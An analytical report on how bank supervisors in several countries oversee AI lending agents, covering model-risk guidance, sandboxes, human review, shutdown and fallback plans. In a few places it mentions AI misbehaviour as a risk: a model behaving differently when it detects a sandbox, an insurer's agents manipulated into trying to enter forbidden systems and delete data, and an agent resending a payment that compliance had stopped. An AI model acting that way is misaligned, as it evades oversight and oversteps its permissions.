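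The exercise is good at finding a bank whose result differs from the others, but it can't find an error that all the banks share. If the true figure were 2%, the eight banks in agreement would all be wrong but would look fine. Agreement among banks is weak evidence for the same reason as agreement among AI models. EU law addresses a related danger by barring supervisors from making corrections that push banks towards a preferred method or cause herd behaviour. The exercise covers models that set capital requirements, not AI lending assistants, but the method would transfer easily. A supervisor could send ten banks the same 1,000 invented loan files. Because it would know the right answers in advance, it would also catch errors that the banks share.

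Hong Kong and the UK have instead set up places where banks can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, opened a "sandbox" for generative AI in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre that provides the computing power. In the first round, ten banks tested 15 uses in areas such as risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. A later round focused more on using AI to check other AI. The evidence on shared errors suggests that the HKMA should ask for samples checked by people in these cases.

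A sandbox lets a bank and its supervisor see common failures before they harm customers. It is less useful for rare failures, because a trial of a few thousand cases can't rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. Banks also volunteer for sandboxes and choose which systems to test, so a supervisor learns most about the systems that banks are happiest to show. A language model may well detect that it is in a sandbox, and could behave differently there than in real use.

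The FCA's AI Live Testing avoids that last problem because firms try their systems in real conditions, with support from the regulator. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Suppose a bank's assistant serves 5,000 customers in such a trial without a serious error. The serious error rate would then probably be below 0.06% for those customers and that version of the model. If the assistant helped to decide loans, the trial would end long before the bank knew which borrowers had repaid.

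In all of these schemes, the banks run most of the tests. Project Noor, which the FSB describes, is meant to give supervisors their own tools. The BIS's innovation centre in Hong Kong leads it, with the HKMA, the FCA and the Saudi central bank. The project aims to build a prototype that shows supervisors what influenced an AI model's decision and how easily a small change in the inputs would alter it. Supervisors could use such a tool on a bank's gradient-boosting model fairly soon. For a foundation model on a developer's servers, they would still need permission to send the model enough queries.

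## What do the rules require, and do they cover generative AI?

Suppose an examiner sends a bank 1,000 invented loan files and finds that its AI agent misreads the applicant's income in 40 of them. The bank replies that a 4% error rate is good enough. To contest this, the examiner needs a standard that the agent fails to meet. Supervisors have had such standards for scorecards for decades. Standards for generative AI vary widely between countries, and in April 2026 the US agencies left it out of their main guidance on models.

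### The American guidance of April 2026

For 15 years, US examiners judged banks' models against guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. Banks treated much of the guidance as compulsory, including a review of every model at least once a year. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes heavy spending on regular validation and documentation. It adds that comments from the industry and the OCC suggest the guidance had come to work more like fixed rules than the agencies intended, especially at small banks.

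On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 26-2 may also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models or do unusual business.

The biggest change is the agencies' statement that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Under a footnote, examiners can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated a lending model can therefore no longer object simply because the guidance recommends validation. They have to show that the omission broke a law or was unsafe or unsound.

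The new text also gives banks more choice about how to validate models. It sets no fixed interval between reviews. A bank with an urgent business need can start using a model before validation is complete, provided it pays more attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restricting its use. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

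The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that when a model is hard to justify by theory, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. This suits boosted trees. No economic theory explains why a model should have 500 trees, but a bank can calculate Shapley values for the model's decisions, or run the same applications through a scorecard and compare the results. The change is sensible, though a bank with several conflicting explanations could present the most favorable one as evidence that its model is sound.

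Vendor models stay in scope. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but they still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes.

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should use its own risk management to decide what controls generative and agentic systems need. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

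At a US bank with $50 billion in assets, the guidance covers three of the four versions of the car loan: the scorecard, the boosted trees and the vendor's score, assuming the vendor uses a statistical model. It does not cover the agent, which the bank and its examiners understand least. If the bank uses a foundation model only to read payslips and lets a scorecard decide, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the foundation model that supplies its figures. An examiner could still ask about those figures, since the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk.

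The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew some of the agency's instructions for examiners, including the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

### The missing request for information

According to the same OCC bulletin, the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request creates no duties, but lets the agencies gather evidence from banks, suppliers and the public before deciding whether to write anything new.

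More than seven months after the agencies promised the request, they do not appear to have issued it, so they have apparently not formally begun to collect the evidence on which they said they would base their next steps. Reuters still described the request as a plan in June. Neither the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December, nor its *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists it, though both include other joint requests for comment, such as one in September on managing the risks of outside suppliers.

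By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks in routine examinations to map where they used AI in higher-risk work, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to Reuters' sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Examiners also asked how banks oversaw vendors and their subcontractors, how they protected customer data, whether they had a "kill switch" and how they would respond if a system failed. One source said that AI now came up in every bank examination. The sources added that examiners were trying to understand what banks were doing and were not yet telling them what to do.

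By October, three US regulators were asking more pointed questions about whether banks used Chinese-developed models, whether they used AI agents to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank that can't answer these questions has probably lost track of its own systems, but an examiner who gets a bad answer still needs grounds for demanding a better one.

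### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing generative and agentic AI more systematically. The OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that uses the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The framework has 16 components, from data and privacy to testing and internal audit. The OCC used AI to help prepare it and intends to update it regularly.

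The main idea of OCC (2026) is that controls could be stronger where a failure would do more harm. It suggests classifying a system by its possible consequences, how much decision-making the bank hands over to it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test than asking whether a system counts as a "model", because relabelling a system doesn't make it less risky.

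Under the framework, an examiner could ask about many aspects of the car-loan agent. Before launch, the bank might record the agent's purpose, which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. Validators might use methods from model risk management but test more often, because the agent's answers vary and its supplier keeps changing the model. The bank might also monitor for rare but serious errors as well as average performance.

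The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. It describes what a bank "may" do. If a bank has no record of what its agent is allowed to do, the examiner can ask why, but can't object on the basis of the framework alone.

About 79% of US banks also have a state supervisor, and in September the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). These materials should be useful at small banks, for which SR 26-2 will often not be relevant.

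### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

One view is that leaving generative AI out was honest and does little harm. Chris Stanley argues in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework. The 2011 guidance assumed that a bank could understand a model fully before using it. Nobody can do that with a system whose supplier keeps updating it and whose users keep finding new uses for it. Banks must still manage their risks, and the laws on how they use a model's output haven't changed.

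Stanley also thinks strict rules could make banks less safe, because criminals don't validate their AI before they attack. A bank that spends a year validating a defensive tool against standards meant for accounting models is exposed during that year.

Others share parts of this view. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management practices to support their use of generative AI and agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. But she has also called for a review of whether the existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", as Goodwin notes. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

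Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, takes the opposite view. It accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly and that removing it made sense, but argues that regulators were wrong to put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, so banks have to guess what counts as a satisfactory answer.

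The article is most persuasive on agents that work together. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When one agent's output becomes the next one's input, it is less clear who is responsible for the result. For example, one agent might read the payslips, a second calculate the applicant's debts and a third recommend a decision. If each handles 95% of files correctly and none corrects another's mistakes, the bank gets about 14% of files wrong (1 − 0.95³), even though each agent's owner could report an error rate of only 5%.

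The argument about speed seems right for detailed technical rules but much weaker for general ones. The OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring stayed in force for 29 years. A duty to test a system before relying on it and to name the person responsible for it would apply to next year's agents as well as this year's. The OCC's framework also shows that an agency can write about a fast-moving technology and revise the text over time.

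Whether general safety duties fill the gap depends on how strong they are, and in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed the main one. Their rule gave "unsafe or unsound practice" its first binding definition, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have caused material financial harm or, if it continues, be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss for the deposit insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

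The rule also sets a common standard for "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners expect a bank to fix. The OCC (2026) wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation.

This makes it harder for examiners to object to an AI agent early. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of capital has used an agent to make $500 million of car loans. The bank expected 3% of them to default, but 5% do, and it loses 40% of each defaulted loan. The agent's mistake costs an extra $4 million, or 0.08% of the bank's capital. An examiner would find it difficult to call that material, even though hundreds of borrowers may have got loans they couldn't repay. If agents had made $20 billion of loans with the same error, the extra loss would be $160 million, or about 3% of capital. The examiner would then have a better case, but only after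 the bank had made the loans.

Missing documents are often the first sign of trouble with a model. If examiners have to prove likely financial harm before objecting to missing records, they may need the evidence that the bank failed to keep. The rule has a reasonable aim, since examiners can waste a bank's time on paperwork that protects nobody. But for AI systems that few people understand, testing records are a large part of the evidence available to examiners.

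Breaches of specific laws give examiners firmer grounds. US law on equal access to credit requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the main reasons, either unprompted or on request. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, whatever technology it uses. If the agent's written reasons for refusing the woman's car loan don't match the factors behind its recommendation, the bank could break this law even if it loses no money.

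Some politicians have asked for more oversight. In September 2026, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on the agencies to drop the new limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed as AI risks grow (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

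Excluding generative AI leaves a gap in US supervision, but a narrower one than it first appears. Examiners can still ask about generative AI, and can act when its use breaks a law or threatens a bank's finances. They have little to rely on when a problem does neither, which is how most model errors begin.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept generative AI within their guidance on models, or have proposed new guidance that covers it.

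The PRA's principles for model risk, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. They apply to British banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, but they cover all of those banks' models, including those used in lending. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, whereas the American definition requires quantitative estimates. An agent that returns a recommendation with written reasons therefore fits the British definition fairly well, although the PRA didn't have agents in mind when it wrote it.

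The PRA's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. A senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework. The PRA suggests that banks consider how easily people can interpret and explain a model when rating its complexity.

For vendor models, the PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards. The bank should also validate its own use of the model and monitor the results. With enough test cases, it could do this for a foundation model. Establishing that the developer's validation meets the bank's standards is much harder, because the developer tested a general-purpose system and may never have considered a specific use such as car loans.

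In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions from 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a bank's AI agent counts as a model. Banks must list their models, rate the risk of each one and match the depth of review to the rating. The supervisor gave them about 20 months to prepare, which suggests it expects many to have work to do.

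The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The draft covers all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents. An institution would list its uses of AI and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance is a useful addition because it would capture advisory systems that a bank can't easily do without, such as the card-fraud agent in the FSB's report. The Authority proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final guidelines.

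| Guidance | Which institutions | Generative AI | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Excluded | April 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with approved capital models | Covered if it fits the broad definition of a model | May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | All federally regulated institutions | Covered as AI | May 2027 |
| Singapore, draft guidelines | All financial institutions | Named explicitly | 12 months after the final version |

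None of these texts is a law, and none sets a maximum error rate. A British or Canadian examiner who objects to the 4% would still have to argue that it is too high for the purpose. But they could start from a published expectation that the bank should have validated the agent, which an American examiner can't do.

### General rules and the AI Act in the EU

The ECB has no separate rulebook for banks' use of AI. Apart from its chapter on machine learning in capital models, it relies on the general duties in EU banking law. Every bank must have sound governance, effective ways to identify and manage its risks, and adequate internal controls. These duties apply to an AI agent just as they do to a scorecard, which is what Machado means when he says the ECB does not supervise technologies.

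The EBA's 2020 guidelines add some detail for lending. A bank that uses automated models to decide loans should understand their methods, data, assumptions and limits. It should be able to trace and audit their inputs and outputs, watch for bias, and regularly check the quality of the results, including by comparing predictions with what happened. The guidelines were written before banks had generative AI, but they don't exclude it. An examiner could use them to object to the car-loan agent on the ground that nobody at the bank understands its method. The bank might answer that it understands the agent well enough for the purpose, and the guidelines don't specify how much understanding is enough.

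The ECB sets its examiners' priorities each year. These guide how examiners spend their time but create no new duties for banks. Its latest three-year plan, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), was published on 19 November 2026. The previous plan had already said supervisors would look more closely at generative AI. Anand and colleagues report that European supervisors were also pressing banks in October to improve their recovery plans, because they feared that advanced AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had thought.

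The AI Act is more specific. Its high-risk category includes most credit scoring of individuals but not fraud detection. It applies whatever kind of AI a system uses, so it covers credit scoring by an agent as well as by boosted trees. A system that assesses only companies falls outside the credit-scoring category.

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. If a bank buys the car-loan agent, the vendor is normally the provider.

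The provider has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable and representative data, and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs automatically, allow people to oversee it, and be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The provider must also give the deployer instructions that explain what the system can do and where it is likely to fail. Before selling a credit-scoring system, the provider must assess whether it complies, but no outside body has to check that assessment.

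The bank, as deployer, must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Before using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A bank can meet some of these duties, including monitoring, by following the governance rules in banking law, which avoids duplication. The EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions.

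These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. A system already in use before then will be covered only once its design changes significantly. This gives banks a reason to bring systems into use before the deadline and leave them unchanged afterwards. It may be hard to tell whether updating the foundation model behind an agent counts as a significant change to its design.

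Developers of foundation models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The vendor of the car-loan agent should therefore receive more information than before, though the Act does not require the model's developer to explain individual outputs.

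A refused applicant can seek an explanation before the end of 2027. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets people ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, when a lender makes it by automated means. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data-protection law similarly entitles people subject to automated decisions to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The woman could use these rights to challenge an explanation that the agent made up, but national authorities and courts enforce them, not the ECB.

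### The FSB's 12 sound practices

The FSB has tried to give banks in all these countries a common starting point. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI, and it published the final version in October. The practices cover generative AI and agents as well as older machine learning, and they address performance testing, explainability and human oversight.

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB has no power to impose them on a bank or a supervisor. They are also written more for the financial institutions that adopt AI than for the authorities that examine those institutions. A bank can learn from them how others have tested a lending assistant, but they give supervisors less guidance on what evidence to accept or when to make a bank stop using a system.

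An examiner can still use the FSB's practices. The Federal Reserve is an FSB member, so even a US examiner could reasonably base questions on them. For the agent that misreads 4% of incomes, the examiner could ask what error rate the bank had decided to accept before it saw the results. If the bank had set a limit of 1%, it would have failed its own standard, but if it had set no limit, the examiner would have good reason to doubt its claim that 4% is good enough. The examiner would then need some other rule to make the bank act.

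## Can human review, limits and fallback plans replace understanding?

The bank whose agent misreads 4% of incomes might reply that its loan officers will catch the mistakes, that it has capped loan sizes, and that it can switch the agent off. Regulators accept such compensating controls where a bank can't fully explain a model. The controls can limit the damage, but a bank has to test them before anyone relies on them. Human review needs the most testing, because experiments show that reviewers often fail to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

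### The controls on one car loan

The FSB's June 2026 draft describes a lender whose new machine-learning model performed somewhat better than its old one but combined hundreds of inputs in ways the lender couldn't follow. The lender set a higher standard for the model's performance and planned to monitor it often. Its consumer-compliance experts removed inputs that were correlated with characteristics a lender may not use. The lender also kept the old model running to compare their results. These measures didn't explain the new model, but they gave the lender several chances to notice a bad result.

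A bank could put similar controls around the car-loan agent. It might let the agent alone approve loans of up to €5,000 each, to a total of €1 million a day, and send larger applications, such as the woman's for €10,000, to a loan officer. The bank could also keep its old scorecard in reserve, name the people who may shut the agent down, and write an exit plan for moving to another supplier.

The cap is the easiest of these controls to trust, because it works even if nobody notices the agent has gone wrong. If a fault goes unnoticed for 20 working days, the agent can lend at most €20 million. If a quarter of that money goes to borrowers who default, and the bank loses 40% of what they borrowed, it loses €2 million. An examiner can check that calculation without knowing anything about foundation models.

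The bank has to build the cap into its payment software because an agent might not follow a written instruction. The FSB's draft also suggests that two people approve transactions above a certain value and that agents have no direct access to payment systems. One institution described in the draft bars its agent from all financial transactions until the institution has done more testing.

A cap on lending does not protect people whom the agent wrongly refuses. The bank could have a loan officer confirm every refusal, but this helps only if the officer can recognise a wrong one.

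### Do reviewers catch the errors?

In the largest relevant experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Participants given a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those given one designed to be fair. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), a research group within the European Commission, the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it.

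In an earlier account of the same project, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, so too much trust in the machine was not the whole problem. The overseers didn't distinguish between a system that deserved their trust and one that didn't, and a reviewer who ignores all advice is no better at spotting bad advice than one who accepts it all.

Green and Chen (2019) found something similar in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked online workers to estimate the risk that borrowers would default, with help from a statistical model. The model improved the workers' estimates, but they could not judge how accurate it was and did not rely on it more when it performed better. Loan officers might have done better than these online workers.

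Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%.

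A more accurate agent can make its reviewers less alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. Reading loan files is a different task, but a loan officer who has seen 99 correct files in a row may well read the hundredth less carefully.

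Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the scanners and recording whether staff spot them. A bank could test its officers in the same way by planting wrong recommendations. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 69%. This is much better evidence of how well human review works than a procedure requiring a person to review every loan.

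The bank should also count how often reviewers overrule the agent when it is right. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 applications a day and gets 80 wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 32 remain. If they also overturn 2% of the 1,920 correct recommendations, they add about 38 new errors. The bank would then be paying for a whole department to reduce daily errors from 80 to about 70.

### How much time does a reviewer have?

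Assume that eight loan officers share those 2,000 applications and that each spends six hours a day on reviews. The time available for one case is:

officers × hours × 3,600 ÷ cases = 8 × 6 × 3,600 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 86 seconds

In 86 seconds, an officer can read the agent's summary and perhaps glance at one payslip. If the agent took 200 steps to reach its recommendation, the officer has less than half a second to check each one. A careful review might take 15 minutes. The bank would need more than 80 officers to do that for every application, so it would save little by using an agent.

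| Cases that go to a person each day | Time for each case |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 200 | 14 minutes 24 seconds |

The FSB's draft also describes using AI to help people oversee AI, partly because of the volume they have to review, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. This saves time, but a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

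It seems better to give reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. The Berlin research institute HIIG argues, from a case study of lending, that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. If the bank's software picks out the 200 most doubtful applications, and these contain half of the agent's 80 errors, one in five of the files an officer reviews is wrong. Errors are then frequent enough to keep the officer alert, and the officer has time to check each file against the payslips. This review misses the other 40 errors, so the bank also needs to check a random sample of the remaining applications.

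Incentives matter as well. An officer whose manager counts completed files will spend less time on each, and one who has to justify every disagreement in writing will disagree less. The FSB suggests rewarding the quality of reviews and investigating people who approve everything. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. Telling reviewers about the bias doesn't give them more time than the 86 seconds they have.

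### When a human decision counts as automated

A bank may say that its staff make the decisions and the agent only advises. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice set a test for such claims in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them an unfavourable score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

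The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave applicants unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision.

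EU data-protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

The ruling sets no percentage. If loan officers accept 1,990 of the agent's 2,000 recommendations, they may be drawing strongly on it, or the agent may be right nearly every time. An examiner can learn more by asking how long the officers spent, whether they opened the original documents, and what happened when they disagreed. Planted errors also help. If the officers accept most of them, the agent is making the decisions, regardless of how the bank's procedures describe the process.

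SCHUFA concerned people's data rights, so it gives bank supervisors no new powers. But supervisors could usefully ask its question, whether the score settles the outcome in practice, about any system that a bank describes as advisory.

### Agents are not employees

In its June draft, the FSB suggested that as banks used more agents, they should adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some appeal because an agent, like a new employee, could have a named manager, a limited set of permissions and a probation period.

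In its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls on agents resemble those on staff, but wanted firms to focus on tracing what an agent did and who had authorised it. It also asked the FSB not to require the same controls for every agent. JPMorgan has an interest in flexible rules, but it was right to doubt the comparison with staff. An employee will usually guess that a compliance officer had a reason for stopping a payment, while an agent clearing a backlog might resend it.

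The FSB dropped the phrase from its final text in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final text also calls for more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher, and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already mentioned human approval for high-risk actions, so the final text mostly strengthens an existing position.

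For the car-loan agent, a trigger might be a loan above €5,000, an income figure that doesn't match the applicant's bank account, or an attempt to open a database the agent doesn't normally use. JPMorgan suggests basing such triggers on an action's consequences, how easily the bank could reverse it, how sensitive it is and whether it affects people outside the bank.

Ordinary software should decide when a trigger applies, because an agent that has misread a payslip may also misjudge whether it needs help, and someone may have tampered with its instructions. DIGIT describes a case from the final text in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't permitted to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

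### Switching the agent off

A shutdown procedure has to specify who may stop the agent, how quickly they can do it and what happens to unfinished work. If the bank stops the car-loan agent at noon, 300 applications may be half complete, and some customers may have received an approval but no money. JPMorgan recommends that agents be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand their work to a person. The FSB describes options ranging from a full stop to a gradual return to human control.

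In August 2012, a faulty installation of ordinary trading software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Knight had no good procedure for responding. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

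A lending agent would lose money far more slowly, so a 45-minute delay might not matter much, but it could matter for an agent that sends payments. In either case, an examiner can ask the bank to switch the agent off on a normal working day and time how long it takes.

### Can the bank still do the work?

Once the agent is off, the bank needs another way to decide loans. If a full decision by hand takes half an hour, the bank's eight officers can handle 96 applications a day, leaving more than 1,900 people waiting. After two working weeks, the backlog would exceed 19,000. A plan to have staff process applications manually may satisfy the auditors, but it would fail within a day.

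The staff may also have lost the skill. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final text lists deskilling among the risks of AI. The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Loan officers could keep in practice by deciding a few dozen applications a week without seeing the agent's recommendation, which would also give the bank decisions to compare with the agent's.

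The old scorecard is a better fallback than people, since it can decide 2,000 applications in moments. But a scorecard that nobody has updated for three years may have become less accurate, and its data feeds may no longer work. The bank can avoid this by running the scorecard every day alongside the agent. The bank also needs to check where the scorecard gets its inputs, because if the foundation model reads the payslips for both systems, the scorecard will stop working when the foundation model does.

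### A second supplier

An exit plan usually names another supplier, which protects the bank only against problems that the two suppliers don't share. Suppose each supplier is out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if outages at a cloud host they share cause 0.4 percentage points of each supplier's 1%, both are down at the same time for about 35 hours a year. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud operations in Virginia disrupted services at the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland.

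If both suppliers build on the same foundation model, changing supplier won't fix that model's errors. The second supplier's agent may misread the same payslips as the first, and both agents would stop working if the model were withdrawn. The bank needs to ask the second supplier which model and cloud it uses, and ask again at each contract renewal.

Even a truly separate supplier takes time to bring in. Checking 30,000 of the new agent's decisions at five minutes each would take the eight officers more than ten weeks and leave them no time for customers. If the first developer gave 60 days' notice before retiring its model, the bank would miss the deadline unless it had already tested the replacement.

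When a bank switches to a replacement model, other banks might be switching to the same one. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB, told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at once. If 50 banks lost the same model and had named the same replacement in their exit plans, the replacement might not have enough computing capacity for all of them.

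### What a supervisor can impose

A supervisor can act on failed controls without being able to explain the model. Suppose examiners plant 100 errors and the loan officers catch 30. The mildest response is a finding that gives the bank six months to improve its reviews. Meanwhile, the supervisor could lower the cap on what the agent may approve, or require people to decide all applications from the self-employed. If the reviews don't improve, it could bar the agent from loan decisions. In the euro area, the ECB can order a bank to reduce the risk in its products and systems, and this power seems broad enough to cover such a ban. The ECB could also require extra capital while the bank made repairs.

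A supervisor can credibly threaten to ban the agent only if the bank's fallback works. If a ban would leave 1,900 applicants a day without an answer, the supervisor will hesitate to impose it, and the bank will know that. This is a good reason to test fallback plans early, while the bank could still give up the agent without much harm.

Supervisors have used such limits for other control failures. In 2021 the German supervisor BaFin restricted the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month because of weaknesses in its defences against money laundering, and lifted the limit only in 2024. Supervisors can also penalise individuals. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB £81,620 for failing to ensure the bank properly managed a supplier before a disastrous move to a new computer system.

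Authorities other than bank supervisors can penalise banks over automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data-protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application and the bank would not give the applicant specific reasons. The applicant had a high income and a good credit record.

The Dutch central bank, as supervisor, ordered the online bank bunq to change how it checked customers for money-laundering risk. Bunq, which used data analysis and machine learning for part of this work, challenged the order in court. In October 2022 the Netherlands' highest court for business regulation upheld some of the criticisms of bunq but ruled that the central bank had not shown that bunq's method of establishing why customers wanted an account was inadequate. A bank has to prove that its capital model is good enough, but for other systems the supervisor may have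 to prove that a system is inadequate, which is hard if it can't examine the system.

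## Do supervisors have the staff, skills and tools?

To prove that a bank's AI system is inadequate, a supervisor needs people who can test it and the tools to do so. Many supervisors doubt that they have enough of either. The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions, surveyed 148 financial supervisors worldwide. "Suptech" is the technology, including AI, that supervisors use in their own work. According to an S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, 56% of the supervisors surveyed said they had limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said their ability to assess AI tools and models was insufficient.

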